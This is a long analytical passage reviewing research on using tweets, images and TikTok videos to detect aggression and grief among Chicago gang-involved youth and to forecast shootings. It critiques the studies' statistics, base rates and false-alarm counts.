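
Blandfort and colleagues built the field's best-documented system for pictures, using the 1,851 tweets with images from 173 users. They first had to decide what the software should look for. Social workers and computer scientists went through many of the tweets together and judged each candidate object by how useful it would be to prevention work, whether software could plausibly find it, and whether it appeared often enough. They settled on nine:

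- person and money;
- handgun and long gun;
- marijuana, joint and lean (a drink made with codeine syrup);
- hand gesture and tattoo, as possible signs of gang affiliation.

The computer scientists did not understand why people in some photographs held a handgun by its clip. In the discussions, they learned that an extended clip is a status symbol in this community and that this grip shows it off.

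Two people drew boxes around the objects in each picture, and a third chose the better version where they differed. The team then trained an object detector, Faster R-CNN. One part of it proposes regions that might contain an object, and another names the object and assigns a confidence score. The first set of image features was the number of handguns, joints and other objects that the detector found in each picture.

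The second set described the picture as a whole. The researchers passed each picture through Inception-v3, a network already trained on a large collection of everyday photographs, and kept the numbers it produced just before the final step, where it names the contents. These numbers can capture things the nine objects leave out, such as the setting, but no outreach worker could tell from them why a post was flagged, whereas a box drawn around a gun is easy to check.

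The researchers combined words and pictures in two ways. In early fusion, they joined the text and image features into one list and trained a single classifier on it. In late fusion, they trained separate classifiers on the text and the image, then used a final classifier to combine the resulting probabilities. Because the final classifier receives only those probabilities, it can't learn that a caption changes the meaning of a photograph. Early fusion can in principle, but it would need many examples of such captions.

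The team compared the systems by average precision. Each system ranks the posts from most to least likely to be aggressive. The score is the average of the precision at each aggressive post, meaning the share of posts ranked up to that point that really are aggressive. If there are three aggressive posts, ranked first, third and sixth, the score is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6) ÷ 3, or 0.72. A random order scores roughly the base rate, which was 0.25 for aggression in this set. The table gives the early-fusion results.

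| Evidence used | Aggression | Loss | Substance use | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Image only | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

Images were more useful than text for detecting aggression, but text was more useful for detecting loss. The words that most strongly indicated loss were "free", "miss", "bro", "love" and "you". Viewers can recognize a photograph of a smiling young man as an expression of loss only if they know he has died.

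Blandfort and colleagues present the average score from combining text and pictures as an 18 percent improvement on the best single source, but combining them did not help much with any one label. The combined system did slightly worse than pictures alone for aggression and scored 0.01 higher than text alone for loss. Using pictures for aggression and substance use, and text for loss, would have given an average of 0.61 without combining them. A worker looking for grieving teenagers therefore needs different software from one looking for hostile teenagers.

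The scores are more trustworthy than those for Chang's text system in one respect, because no user's tweets appeared in both the training and the test set. But they apply only to posts with pictures, and a tweet counted as aggressive if any one labeller called it that. Even by that standard, the image-only system had a precision of 0.49 and a recall of 0.62, which implies that it flagged about 580 tweets. Only 185 tweets in the whole set were aggressive by majority vote, so if the system had caught all of them, they would still have made up less than a third of the tweets it flagged.

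### Why the detector missed the guns

The researchers also gave a simple classifier the boxes that people had drawn around objects, as a stand-in for a perfect detector. Average precision for aggression rose from 0.41 with the software's own detections to 0.54, and for substance use from 0.33 to 0.72. Handguns and hand gestures mattered most for aggression. Removing handguns from the list of objects lowered the score by 0.15, and removing hand gestures lowered it by 0.09. Better object detection would therefore help, especially for substance use. For aggression, even perfect detection of the nine objects did no better than the best image-only system (0.55), although it gave a better balance of precision and recall.

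The detector was far from perfect. Some objects were too rare in the tweets, so the team searched Tumblr, a blogging site, by keyword and added about 100 pictures for most of these objects. They trained the detector on both collections and tested it on each separately. Average precision for objects is based on a ranking of the detector's boxes, where a box counts as correct if it matches one that a person drew.

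| Object | Examples in tweets | Score on tweets | Examples from Tumblr | Score on Tumblr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handgun | 164 | 0.13 | 41 | 0.74 |
| Long gun | 15 | 0.29 | 105 | 0.85 |
| Joint | 185 | 0.01 | 113 | 0.57 |
| Tattoo | 227 | 0.08 | 33 | 0.84 |
| Hand gesture | 572 | 0.28 | 2 | 0.83 |
| Person | 1,368 | 0.80 | 74 | 0.95 |
| Average of all nine | | 0.29 | | 0.81 |

(The hand-gesture score on Tumblr rests on two pictures, and the long-gun score on tweets varied enormously between test runs.)

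Blandfort and colleagues looked through both collections and found why the detector did better on the keyword-search images than on the tweets. A keyword search for guns returns photographs in which the gun is the main subject. In the tweets, the gun is usually somewhere in a picture of something else, such as a group of friends.

A detector's score applies only to pictures like those it was tested on. If the researchers had tested only on Tumblr, they would have reported 0.74 for handguns, and an outreach group would have received a tool that was nearly useless on posts from its own neighbourhood. Pooling the two sources hides this problem almost as much. The pooled average for all nine objects was 0.54, which the researchers call rather good. A group offered such software should ask for its score on pictures from local accounts.

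The researchers believe the only solution is to collect more pictures from similar users. This would probably help, but unfamiliar pictures can't be the whole explanation, because four in five of the handgun examples already came from tweets. Small, half-hidden objects are also harder to detect. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) describes a detector of the same type, trained on 400 images. It had an average precision of 0.41 overall and 0.15 for small objects, and it mistook a mobile phone and an infrared thermometer for firearms. Mistaking phones for guns would be a serious problem on social media, where people often post photos of themselves holding phones.

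A weak object detector can still raise a classifier's score. The aggression classifier did better when it counted objects detected with at least 10 percent confidence than when it required 50 percent. At the lower threshold, it gave joints a substantial weight as a sign of aggression (0.42), but the weight was close to zero (0.05) when people marked the joints by hand. Blandfort and colleagues suspect that the classifier was relying on the detector's false alarms. Whatever was mistaken for joints seems to have been more common in aggressive posts. If so, a worker could be told that a joint was detected in a post that had none, even if the post was correctly flagged as aggressive.

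### Hand signs and newer models

The 2018 detector had a single label for hand gestures, so even with perfect accuracy it could not distinguish a gang sign held up in support from the same sign held down as an insult. The team planned to add labels for specific gestures later.

Vision-language models, which take pictures and text together and answer in ordinary language, can recognise objects without training for each one, but how well they do depends on how common the object was in the material they learned from. *When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?* (2025) tested Gemini and GPT-4 on finding objects they had no special training for. The models found 79 to 82 percent of products that are common on the web, but only 30 to 32 percent of specialised equipment with fewer than 500 pictures online. Handguns are common on the web, so such models should recognise a visible one. A hand sign used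 by one faction on a few blocks is more like the rare equipment, and pictures of it seldom have captions explaining it.

Recognising a gesture is also easier than judging what it means in context. *SafeGesture* (Kim, Afroogh and Jiao, 2026) paired each of 600 photographs of six everyday gestures, such as an open palm and a thumbs-up, with eight settings, including a building site, a hospital ward and a living room. The models had to name the gesture and choose whether a safety system should stop everything, give a warning, call for help, do nothing, or check with a person because the evidence was insufficient.

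GPT-4o named the gesture correctly 98.4 percent of the time but chose the right response only 53.3 percent of the time. Always giving the most common answer for each setting, without looking at the picture, would have scored 58.3 percent. Telling the models which gesture it was raised their scores by at most 3.2 points, so failing to recognize the gesture was not the main problem. Checking with a person was the right answer in a quarter of cases. GPT-4o chose it about that often, but three of the four smaller open models never did, and the fourth did so 16 times in 4,800. An outreach tool would often need that answer, because a stranger to the neighbourhood usually can't tell what a sign means. The researchers agreed on the right answers themselves, for only 48 combinations of gesture and setting, and they concede that some are open to dispute.

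*Mind the Gesture* (Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) tested eight vision-language models on gestures that are harmless in one place and offensive in another, which makes them closer to gang signs. The test set has 288 pairings of 25 gestures with 85 countries, and people from each region rated how offensive the gesture was there. Several of the models, including GPT-4o, recognised 70 to 87 percent of the offensive gestures but called most harmless ones offensive, recognising only 30 to 42 percent of them as harmless. Adding a description of the scene lowered that to 15 to 33 percent. The models also tended to assume American meanings. GPT-4o approved a gesture for its American meaning in 82.8 percent of the cases where it would give offence locally.

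GPT-4o overestimated offence in one test and underestimated danger in the other, where it failed to flag a needed intervention far more often than it flagged a needless one (20.4 against 2.9 percent of items). These results don't show which way it would err on a Chicago hand sign. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the leading models of late 2026 are much more capable, but better reasoning alone can't supply a local fact missing from both the picture and the training data, such as which faction a sign insults. A developer could give the model a glossary written by community experts and measure how much it helps. The Chicago tweets include 572 with hand gestures and would make a good test, but the Columbia team did not release the pictures, so outsiders can't run a new model on them.

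### Video and staged gang life

A gesture in a video may be clear only while the hand is moving. Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, tested models on moving traffic gestures, such as a person waving a car through, and found none reliable enough to trust. According to Kim and colleagues, the models' F1 scores for classifying the gestures were between 0.14 and 0.39, compared with 0.70 for a human expert. Unlike most gang signs, traffic gestures are meant for strangers to understand.

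A video can also be accurate in every detail and still be a performance. The criminologist John Leverso and his co-authors analysed 397 public TikTok videos associated with Latino gangs in Chicago. University of Cincinnati's *‘GangTok’* (2026), a summary from Leverso's university, lists three genres:

- memorials to places, which document where gangs are or were;
- traditional "gangbanging" performances, which assert an identity and provoke rivals;
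- role-play of gang life inside the video game Grand Theft Auto V.

The researchers found posts by people who seemed authentic alongside posts by imitators and people on the edge of gang life. Leverso told the university that "insider–outsider boundaries blur in ways that complicate simple content-level interpretations." According to another summary, *Leverso and Hess Author Analysis of Street Gang Content, Culture, and Roleplay* (2026), from CSDE, a research centre at the University of Washington, users tend to keep to one genre.

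Gang membership is hard to infer from symbols when imitators use them too, a problem the Twitter profile classifiers already had. The study could assess how authentic a video seemed but not who made it, so it doesn't show what share of the posters belonged to a gang. It also covers only Latino gangs on one platform, and the mix of members and imitators may differ elsewhere.

The older Twitter research had a partial safeguard, because it found users through their contacts with people the researchers already knew about. On TikTok an algorithm decides who sees a video, so a poster's audience may be mostly strangers and reveal much less about his ties. Leverso's earlier work used Facebook, where social connections are easier to see.

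The game videos are the easiest to identify. A gun detector could flag them all because the characters carry realistic weapons, but software or a person can usually recognise game footage. Users also tend to keep to one genre, so checking the rest of the account would often resolve any doubt. Performances filmed on a real street are much harder to identify, and an imitator's video may still name a real gang or insult a real dead man. Rivals who see it cannot tell any better than the software whether he is in a gang.

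## Forecasting shootings from posts

Even a classifier that labelled every post, picture and hand sign correctly would describe only what people have already posted. Researchers have tried to use posts to forecast what a person will post next, how much violence a neighbourhood or city will see, and whether a particular person will shoot someone or get shot.

*Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2022) makes its forecasts from police records, but it sets two requirements for work of this kind. A forecast may use only information available at the time, and researchers must test the model on data they did not use to build it, because a model nearly always fits the data it learned from better than new data. Most studies that start from posts fit their models to all their data at once, so they can show that two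 things were correlated in the past, but not how well one could have predicted the other.

### The next post

Researchers reading the tweets of Gakirah Barnes and her friends noticed that mourning generally came before threats. Patton, Rambow and colleagues tested this in *Expressions of loss predict aggressive comments on Twitter among gang-involved youth* (2018), using 2,256 tweets from 235 users in her network, each labelled as aggression, loss or other. Most users contributed few tweets, with an average of about ten and a range of one to 200.

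They took each pair of consecutive tweets that a user posted within 24 hours and counted how often each label followed each of the others. Then they shuffled the order of the tweets 1,000 times and counted again each time. For each step from one label to another, the table gives the share of shuffles in which that step occurred more often than in the real data. A value near 0 means the step is more common than expected by chance, and a value near 1 means it is rarer.

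| Label of the earlier tweet | Next tweet: aggression | Next tweet: loss | Next tweet: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 0 | 0.995 | 0.984 |
| Loss | 0.217 | 0 | 1 |
| Other | 1 | 0.345 | 0.03 |

The three p-values below 0.05 are all for steps from one label to the same label, so people tended to follow a post with another of the same kind. More than a fifth of the random shuffles contained more steps from loss to aggression than the users' actual posts did, which by the usual standard is no evidence that aggression tends to come right after mourning. Only 25 of the 235 users ever made that step.

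The table does contain a weaker hint about the order. If users mostly repeat themselves, steps between different labels should be rare. The step from aggression to loss was much rarer than expected by chance, but the step from loss to aggression was not.

The researchers' better-known result comes from a regression that predicts how many aggressive tweets a user posts on a given day:

log(expected aggressive tweets) = *a* + *u* + *b*₁L₁ + *b*₂L₂ + *b*₃L₃ + *b*₄L₄

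L₁ to L₄ are the numbers of loss tweets the user posted one, two, three and four days earlier, and *u* allows for some users always being more aggressive than others. One loss tweet was associated with 13 percent more aggressive tweets the next day (95 percent confidence interval 3.5 to 23 percent) and 21 percent more two days later (12 to 30 percent). Loss tweets from three or four days earlier had no reliable association with aggressive tweets.

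This result can be right even though the shuffling test found nothing, because the test covers only the very next tweet, while the regression counts tweets by day. But the effect is small in absolute terms. For a teenager who averages one aggressive tweet every ten days, one mourning tweet would raise the expected number from 0.10 to 0.113 the next day and to 0.121 the day after. It would take about 29 mourning tweets to produce one extra aggressive tweet.

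The increase could also have causes other than grief turning into anger. After a friend's death, a teenager may tweet far more than usual about everything for several days. Tweets expressing grief and anger would then rise together, and the model as described has no term for how much a user tweeted each day. Adding one would help separate the two explanations. A few heavy posters could also account for much of the increase, since most users contributed little.

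Patton and colleagues had no data on shootings, so their study does not predict them. Their aggression label also includes insults and any mention of physical violence. They nevertheless suggest that outreach groups could use the two days after a loss tweet to prevent offline violence by offering grief counselling. Workers could offer it on the day of the tweet without any forecast.

### Grief in gang territories

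*A human-machine partnered approach for identifying social media signals* (Stuart, Riley and Pourreza, 2020) cites the 13 and 21 percent figures as preliminary evidence that online grief may foreshadow violence both online and offline. It also acknowledges that no research had established how aggressive posts relate to offline violence. The study follows neighbourhoods instead of individual users, partly so that nobody could use the method to single out a person.

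Fewer than one tweet in a hundred carries a location, which makes it hard to tell which neighbourhood a tweet concerns. During fieldwork on the South Side, the researchers found that people who live in a gang's territory, including those outside the gang, often use the gang's name for the neighbourhood and put it in tweets about the dead. They therefore searched for tweets from 2012 to 2016 that combined a gang's name with "RIP", "Rest Up" or "Long Live". After they removed retweets and trained a classifier to discard irrelevant results, they had 12,486 grief tweets from 18 territories. They had begun with 57 territories, but the other 39 had fewer than 100 relevant tweets over the five years, the minimum they set for a stable online presence.

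They then looked for days when a territory's grief tweets rose far above their usual level, and kept the top 1 percent. This gave 114 spikes, averaging 12 or 13 tweets each. For each spike, they used the tweets to identify who had died and checked the name against sources such as newspapers' homicide databases. They confirmed a death for 91 of the 114 spikes, or 80 percent. (They report 83.4 percent, the average of the 18 territories' separate rates.) In the territory with the most tweets, only seven of 14 spikes matched a death. One gang's name resembles a nickname for the singer Taylor Swift, and birthday greetings from her fans caused a false spike.

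The match rate is less impressive than it seems because a tweet containing "RIP" and a name nearly always refers to someone who has died, and a match did not require the death to be recent. Of the 91 matched spikes, 30 followed a recent death, 35 fell on an anniversary or birthday of someone who had died earlier, and 26 fitted neither description.

Outreach workers probably learn little from spikes that follow a recent death, since they already respond to shootings and the method needs a full day of tweets before it can detect anything. On 9 March 2012, for example, five people tweeted about Joshua Williams, a 16-year-old who had been killed the day before. A worker in that neighbourhood would very likely have heard about the killing by then.

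Anniversaries are more promising because friends often gather in public to mark them, and rivals may know where to find the group. On 12 April 2011, residents of South Shore met in an empty lot to remember Fazon Robinson, who had died at 18. Members of a rival gang opened fire and wounded five people, including a ten-year-old boy. An outreach group could keep a list of birthdays and dates of death without reading tweets, but tweets might show which of those dates people plan to mark with a gathering, and where.

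The remaining spikes can have causes unrelated to new tension. In November 2012, two months after the death of the rapper Joseph Coleman, known as Lil JoJo, many people interacted with his music video on YouTube. YouTube posted this activity to their Twitter accounts with "RIP JOJO" in the title, which produced a spike in measured grief in his gang's territory.

The study examines how tweets changed after deaths and does not test whether shootings became more likely after a spike. The researchers could have run that test, since they had the dates and territories and Chicago publishes its crime records, but it would have had limited power. Suppose a shooting happens in a given territory on one day in fifty. The three days after each of the 114 spikes total 342 days, so chance alone would produce about seven shootings. Twenty shootings would have stood out clearly, but nine or ten could easily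 be luck. To detect a moderate rise in risk, researchers would need more territories or more years of data.

### The next day's violence across a city

Fowler connected posts to recorded violence for Chicago as a whole, because the tweets lacked specific locations. In the dissertation, Fowler predicts the next day's number of homicides, assaults with a deadly weapon and criminal sexual assaults, which together averaged about 55 a day in the city. *Predicting Violent Crime with Gang Social Media Postings* (2019), an earlier conference paper from the project, looked at daily increases in a city's crime.

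The inputs came from the 143,700 tweets by 92 users. One classifier marked 16,466 of them as aggressive, and another picked out those expressing loss. Fowler gave each of these tweets a credibility score, added up the scores for each day, and fitted this model to 1,311 days between 2014 and 2018:

violent crimes tomorrow = *a* + *b*₁A + *b*₂A² + *b*₃L + *b*₄R + *b*₅H + controls

A is the day's total credibility score for aggressive tweets, and L is the total for loss tweets. R is the number of retweets, likes and mentions, and H is the average number of hours until a tweet's first retweet. The controls are temperature, season, major events and the number of violent crimes on each of the previous six days.

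The controls alone explained 42.5 percent of the variation in daily crime. Adding the posts raised this to 43.4 percent and lowered the model's typical error from about 9.4 crimes a day to about 9.3. Some of that gain would have appeared even if the posts contained no information, because extra variables always improve a model's fit to the data it was built on. The posts added 0.9 points, whereas five columns of random numbers would have added about 0.2. Fowler held back no days for testing this model, so the posts would probably add less on new days.

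The model also falls short of a true forecast because its major events, as the dissertation defines them, happen on the same day as the crimes it predicts. Fowler coded these events by hand afterwards. They include controversial verdicts and the deaths of popular gang members, which a forecaster could not always know about the day before.

Fowler also tried a version that used simpler daily counts instead of the summed scores. The posts contributed little in a stepwise procedure, which adds variables one at a time according to how much each improves the fit.

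| Predictor | Variation in daily crime explained (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Temperature | 37.0 |
| Violent crimes on six of the previous seven days | 6.8 |
| Season | 0.9 |
| Major event | 0.2 |
| Number of "credible" aggressive tweets | 0.4 |
| Number of tweets with a link | 0.4 |
| Time until the first retweet | 0.3 |
| Number of tweets with a hashtag | 0.3 |

Violent crime in Chicago rises in warm weather, and public forecasts give the next day's temperature. The number of posts containing a link helped the model's predictions as much as the number containing credible aggression, which is hard to explain if the model was detecting threats.

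The association between aggression and crime was also in the wrong direction, with *fewer* violent crimes the day after more credible aggression (a correlation of −0.169). Fowler added the squared term, A², so that the relationship could change direction. In a model without controls, it turned upwards at a daily score of about 75, but the average daily score was 13, with a standard deviation of 16. In the full model, the coefficients imply a turn at roughly 45, which is still two standard deviations above the average. Fowler treats this upturn as confirming that aggressive tweets signal violence, but the fitted relationship was negative on the great majority of days, so an agency using the model would usually expect less violence the day after threats increased.

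It is unclear why the correlation is negative. The same 92 accounts supplied the tweets for five years, during which violence in the city surged and then fell back. If the account owners tweeted more or less as they got older, that gradual change could produce a positive or negative correlation even if the tweets had no connection to the crimes.

The results for retweets are weaker than reported in the dissertation. Fowler describes both R and H as significant at the 0.001 level, but their t-statistics of about 1.8 and 1.7 correspond to p-values of roughly 0.07 and 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

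A more basic problem with the label "credible" is that Fowler's models predicted it from the same features used to assign it. A tweet earned points for such things as retweets, likes, followers, links and hashtags, so these features were bound to be significant indicators of credibility, as Fowler reported. Retweets and likes had by far the largest effect. An increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds that an aggressive tweet counted as credible by 17, and the odds for a loss tweet by more than 400. A tweet needed 4.5 points to count as credible, and enough retweets and likes earned it two.

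Two local experts reviewed 99 scored tweets and disagreed on only two, so the scores may reflect what people in the neighbourhood find believable. But Fowler did not test whether people who wrote high-scoring tweets were more likely to commit violence than those who wrote low-scoring ones. Arrest records were available for some users, but Fowler used them to assign the scores, so they could not provide an independent test. The link to next-day crime does not have this problem, because the crime counts come from the police, but it is too weak and inconsistent to show that the label works.

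Even an accurate forecast of the number of violent crimes in the city tomorrow wouldn't tell an outreach worker which block to visit or whom to call to stop a particular shooting. Many of those crimes would be sexual assaults or domestic attacks that have nothing to do with gangs. The 92 users would also be a tiny sample of the 150,000 gang members that Fowler's quoted estimate puts in Chicago, even if all of them were members.

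A city could use the count to decide how many ambulance crews or officers to put on duty, but the weather forecast and last week's crime figures work nearly as well. A more useful model would forecast shootings in each gang's territory, using gang names to locate the tweets as Stuart and colleagues did, and would be tested on later months.

*Words matter when gangs cyberbang*, the 2026 paper, evidently uses the same dataset, since it also has 143,700 tweets. It again treats follower counts, hashtags and retweets as indicators of a credible signal. According to its abstract, the model gives law enforcement "advanced tools to anticipate crime", but the abstract gives no figure for accuracy or for improvement over predictions based on weather and past crime. If the label was built the same way as in the dissertation, it has the same circularity.

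### One person's risk

The strongest forecasts for individuals in Chicago use police records rather than posts. Heller and colleagues used records on 643,914 people to predict who would suffer a gunshot wound, fatal or not, in the next 18 months. Their model had more than 1,400 inputs, including each person's age, arrests and experience as a victim of crime, along with the arrest and victimization histories of others involved in the same incidents. They made predictions for the 327,127 people with at least one arrest or two reports as a victim in the previous 50 months.

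Almost 13 percent of the 500 people at the highest predicted risk became shooting victims within the 18 months. The rate was 0.7 percent among everyone for whom the researchers made a prediction and 0.1 percent among all Chicagoans, so the top group's rate was about 128 times the citywide rate. The researchers measured this on data they had not used to build the model, so the result meets both of their requirements for a forecast. Most of the 500 did not become victims in that period, but the researchers estimate that a programme that halved the whole group's risk would still be worth up to $134,400 per person.

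The model predicts victims because records of shooters are so poor. In the early 2010s, police made an arrest in fewer than half of Chicago's homicides and fewer than a tenth of its non-fatal shootings. A model trained on arrests would partly learn whom the police tend to arrest. Gunshot victims, by contrast, nearly always need medical care, and healthcare providers in Illinois must report gunshot wounds to the police. The racial and age make-up of the predicted victims almost exactly matched that of the actual victims.

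The same reasoning applies to posts. Most classifiers in this field look for aggression, which suggests a search for future shooters, but a model trained to find shooters would have to rely on the same incomplete arrest records. It would be better to predict who will be shot. The signs might then include receiving threats or having lost several friends, as well as making threats.

Posts could improve on police records by covering more people. The record-based model made predictions for 74 percent of the Black men who became shooting victims in the period, but for half or fewer of the victims in other groups, because the rest had too little recent police contact. A 15-year-old with no record may still have a public account with many threats and posts about funerals. To show that posts help predict shootings among such people, researchers would need a sample that does not start from police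 files and would have to follow it until enough shootings had occurred.

Posts might also help with timing, since a worker can't use an 18-month forecast to decide whom to call this week. If about 64 of the 500 highest-risk people become victims over 78 weeks, each has on average about a 1 in 600 chance of being shot in any particular week. A feud that has just flared up online might raise that chance considerably, and police records may not show the feud until someone reports a crime. Even a tenfold increase would bring the risk to only about 1 in 60 for that week. A phone call would be reasonable at that level, but much more drastic action would be hard to justify.

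A fair test would build one model from police records and another from the same records plus posts, then compare their predictions for a later period. The posts would have to do more than identify people already known from the records to be high-risk. Some of what posts reveal, such as who spends time with whom, overlaps with records of people arrested together, so posts might add little.

Such a test would require researchers to match accounts to real people. Fowler did this for some users, but it is hard to do on a large scale because people use nicknames and, according to an estimate the dissertation quotes, some gang members open as many as fifty accounts. It would also create a file linking names, posts and predicted risk, and Stuart and his co-authors designed their method to avoid that kind of individual targeting. Heller and her co-authors see legal, ethical and practical barriers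 to using their predictions to direct police rather than social services.

A recent survey suggests that online information may improve forecasts only modestly. Mehari, O'Connor and colleagues (2026), in *Social-Ecological Predictors of Violent Firearm Use Among Youth*, surveyed 1,126 students at four public high schools in one south-eastern American county. About 11 percent said they had used a gun against someone, including in self-defence. The students also reported how much violence and crime they saw in the media, including photos that people they knew had posted of themselves with guns.

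Students who saw more of this had 47 percent higher odds of having used a gun against someone, before the researchers accounted for the students' friends, families, schools and behaviour. After they did, the link was no longer significant, but students with a friend who had committed a violent crime still had roughly double the odds. The survey is only indirect evidence about forecasting from posts, because it measured what students saw rather than what they posted, combined online photos with other media, and asked about past gun use. But it shows that a link between online content and gun violence can stop being significant once researchers account for other parts of a person's life.

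Posts that discuss violent action or plans may matter more than posts that are merely hostile. *Online signals of extremist mobilization*, an analysis of 119,473 social-media posts, found that talk of violent action, planning and logistics was related to whether people took extremist action, but hateful or ideological content was not. Extremists usually prepare their attacks over a longer period than young people in a street feud, so the finding may not apply to feuds. If it did, Barnes's tweet about taking a crate of guns to a rival gang's territory would deserve more attention than her many insults, but a classifier trained on the broad aggression label treats them alike.

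### How few studies check posts against other records

*Mapping social media analytics in firearm injury exposure research* (2025), a review from Columbia University's nursing school, screened 742 records from five databases and found 16 studies, published since 2014, that met its criteria. All 16 used X. Only two tried to connect posts to public-health or law-enforcement data, according to the school's summary of the review, *Could Social Media Analytics Help Predict Gun Violence*.

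The 16 studies cover more than feuds between young people. "Exposure" to firearm injury includes witnessing a shooting and seeing media coverage of one, and the studies defined exposure and risk in different ways. Many analysed the topics or mood of posts, which shows what people say about gun violence but doesn't predict where shootings will happen. Most of the studies did not involve forecasting shootings, so the review is not enough to determine whether posts can be used to do so.

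The reviewers last searched the databases in February 2025, so they could not have included the 2026 model built on Fowler's dataset. They recommend using more platforms, consistent measures, stronger links to health data and designs that follow people or places over time. Few of the 16 studies followed people or places over time, and without doing so researchers cannot tell whether a post came before or after a shooting.

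## Testing a system and counting its false alarms

An outreach group considering one of these classifiers can't tell directly from the published scores how many alerts would be wrong. That number depends on how common aggressive posts are among the posts the group scans, and researchers' test sets usually contain a much higher proportion of them than an ordinary feed does.

### From published scores to alerts

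In Chang and colleagues' set of 4,936 labelled tweets, 6.7 percent were aggressive, and their best system had a precision of 38.3 percent and a recall of 46.4 percent. Suppose an outreach group ran it on 10,000 posts with the same share of aggression. About 666 posts would be aggressive, and the system would find 309 of them and miss 357. It would also flag 498 posts that were not aggressive, so the group would get 807 alerts, most of them wrong. The false-positive rate would be 498 out of 9,334 non-aggressive posts, or about 5.3 percent.

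If recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, this formula gives the precision for any other base rate:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The table applies it to 10,000 posts. The last column assumes that someone reads 100 alerts an hour.

| Base rate | Aggressive posts | Alerts | Correct alerts | Share correct | Reading time per correct alert |
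|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | 666 | 807 | 309 | 38% | 1.6 minutes |
| 1% | 100 | 575 | 46 | 8% | 7 minutes |
| 0.1% | 10 | 538 | 5 | 0.9% | 70 minutes |

When the base rate falls, the number of correct alerts falls in proportion, but the number of false alerts hardly changes because nearly all the posts were already harmless. For half the alerts to be correct at a base rate of 0.1 percent, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.05 percent, roughly 115 times lower than it was.

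The table's simplifying assumption is probably wrong in detail. Strangers' posts about dinner may be easier to dismiss than harmless posts by young people in the middle of a feud, which would lower the false-positive rate in a citywide scan. Song lyrics and sports talk could raise it. But no plausible change in that rate would make up for a 60-fold drop in the base rate.

No one has measured how often a shooting follows an aggressive post. As an illustration, suppose that one aggressive post in 200 is followed by a related shooting. Then one or two of the 309 correct alerts would precede a shooting, which is about one in every 520 alerts overall. If only 1 percent of posts were aggressive, it would be one in 2,500. One or two of the 357 missed posts would also precede a shooting. These figures exclude shootings that follow posts with no aggression in them, such as the address posted on Gakirah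 Barnes's account, which a classifier would be counted as correct for ignoring.

### Scores that flatter a system

Fowler chose an aggression classifier with an accuracy of 0.82. Of the 1,226 labelled tweets, 1,015 were not aggressive, so a program that never flagged anything would have had an accuracy of 0.83 on the whole set.

The comparison is a little kinder on the fifth of the tweets that Fowler kept for testing. One of the rejected classifiers appears to have flagged nothing there, and its accuracy was 0.79. Fowler's published averages fit a test set of 246 tweets, 52 of them aggressive, in which the chosen classifier found 22 of the 52 and wrongly flagged 15 others. So it did better than silence, but it missed more than half of what it was looking for. If the same rates held across all 143,700 tweets, about 60 percent of the 16,466 that it flagged as aggressive would be false alarms,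 and Fowler's crime forecasts relied on those flags. (With only 15 errors to go on, that figure is rough.)

Chang's system has the same problem with accuracy. It would sort about 91 percent of posts correctly, and never flagging would get 93 percent.

An F1 score is hard to interpret without the base rate, because when the base rate is high, a program can score fairly well by flagging everything. Blandfort and colleagues tested such a program on their tweets with pictures, a quarter of which counted as aggressive, and it scored 0.40. Their best text-only classifier scored 0.43, and the one using the word and emotion features from 2016 scored 0.34. On Chang's tweets, flagging everything would score only about 12 on the 0-to-100 scale, so the 42 that Chang's system scored is a real improvement.

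### Testing on the posts a system will meet

A live system reads new posts by people it has never seen. Chang's team shuffled the tweets partly so that training and test posts would not come from different periods. This keeps the comparison between classifiers stable but removes a difficulty that anyone using the system would face. Blandfort's team put each user's posts in either the training set or the test set, but did not separate posts by month. A fair test would train on posts up to some date, then test on later posts by people outside the training data, since Murthy and colleagues' classifier lost about half its recall on a new circle of users.

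Strictly separating training and test data leaves less of the scarce data for each. A test set with a fifth of the 329 aggressive tweets in Chang's data would contain 66. With so few, a measured recall of 46 percent could be off by 12 points either way, which is a reason to label more posts.

Slang and names change quickly, and classifiers become less accurate as they do. *No Time Like the Present* (2022), a study of automated comment moderation, trained classifiers on posts from one period and tested them on posts from others. Performance fell as the gap between periods widened, but mostly when the test posts were newer than the training posts. It declined little or not at all on older posts, so a developer who tests a new system on an old archive may miss the problem. The arrival of COVID-19, with its new vocabulary, caused a large drop at once. A killing in a feud could have a similar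 effect, because people would start to mourn or insult the victim by name.

*Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2023) compared random splits of the data with splits by date and found that splitting by date lowered scores most for abusive posts. In one dataset covering two years, F1 fell by 17.8 points for abusive posts and by 1.6 for the rest. The classifiers found fewer abusive posts, though those they flagged were more likely to be abusive. If an outreach group's system aged in the same way, it would send fewer alerts, with a smaller share of false alarms, and the workers might conclude that the neighbourhood had calmed down.

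Large language models also seem to struggle as language changes, though the evidence is easy to misread. Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60, which the researchers treat as a failure to keep up with changing language. But one small model seems never to have labelled a post hateful, and its scores imply that about half the posts were hateful in 2017 and only 29 percent in 2022. Given those shares, GPT-4o's scores imply that it caught about 81 percent of the hateful posts in both years, while its false-positive rate rose from roughly 31 to 36 percent. Most of the apparent decline came from hateful posts becoming rarer. A group that tracks a system over the years should therefore record recall and the false-positive rate separately.

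A second experiment in *Hatevolution* is more relevant to slang. The researchers took 341 sentences and replaced one word in each with a newly coined word that meant the same thing. GPT-4o changed its answer in 9.4 percent of cases, and six of the 20 models did so more than 10 percent of the time. Community experts could write such sentence pairs for one neighbourhood every few months, and a rising number of changed answers would show that the system needed new training data.

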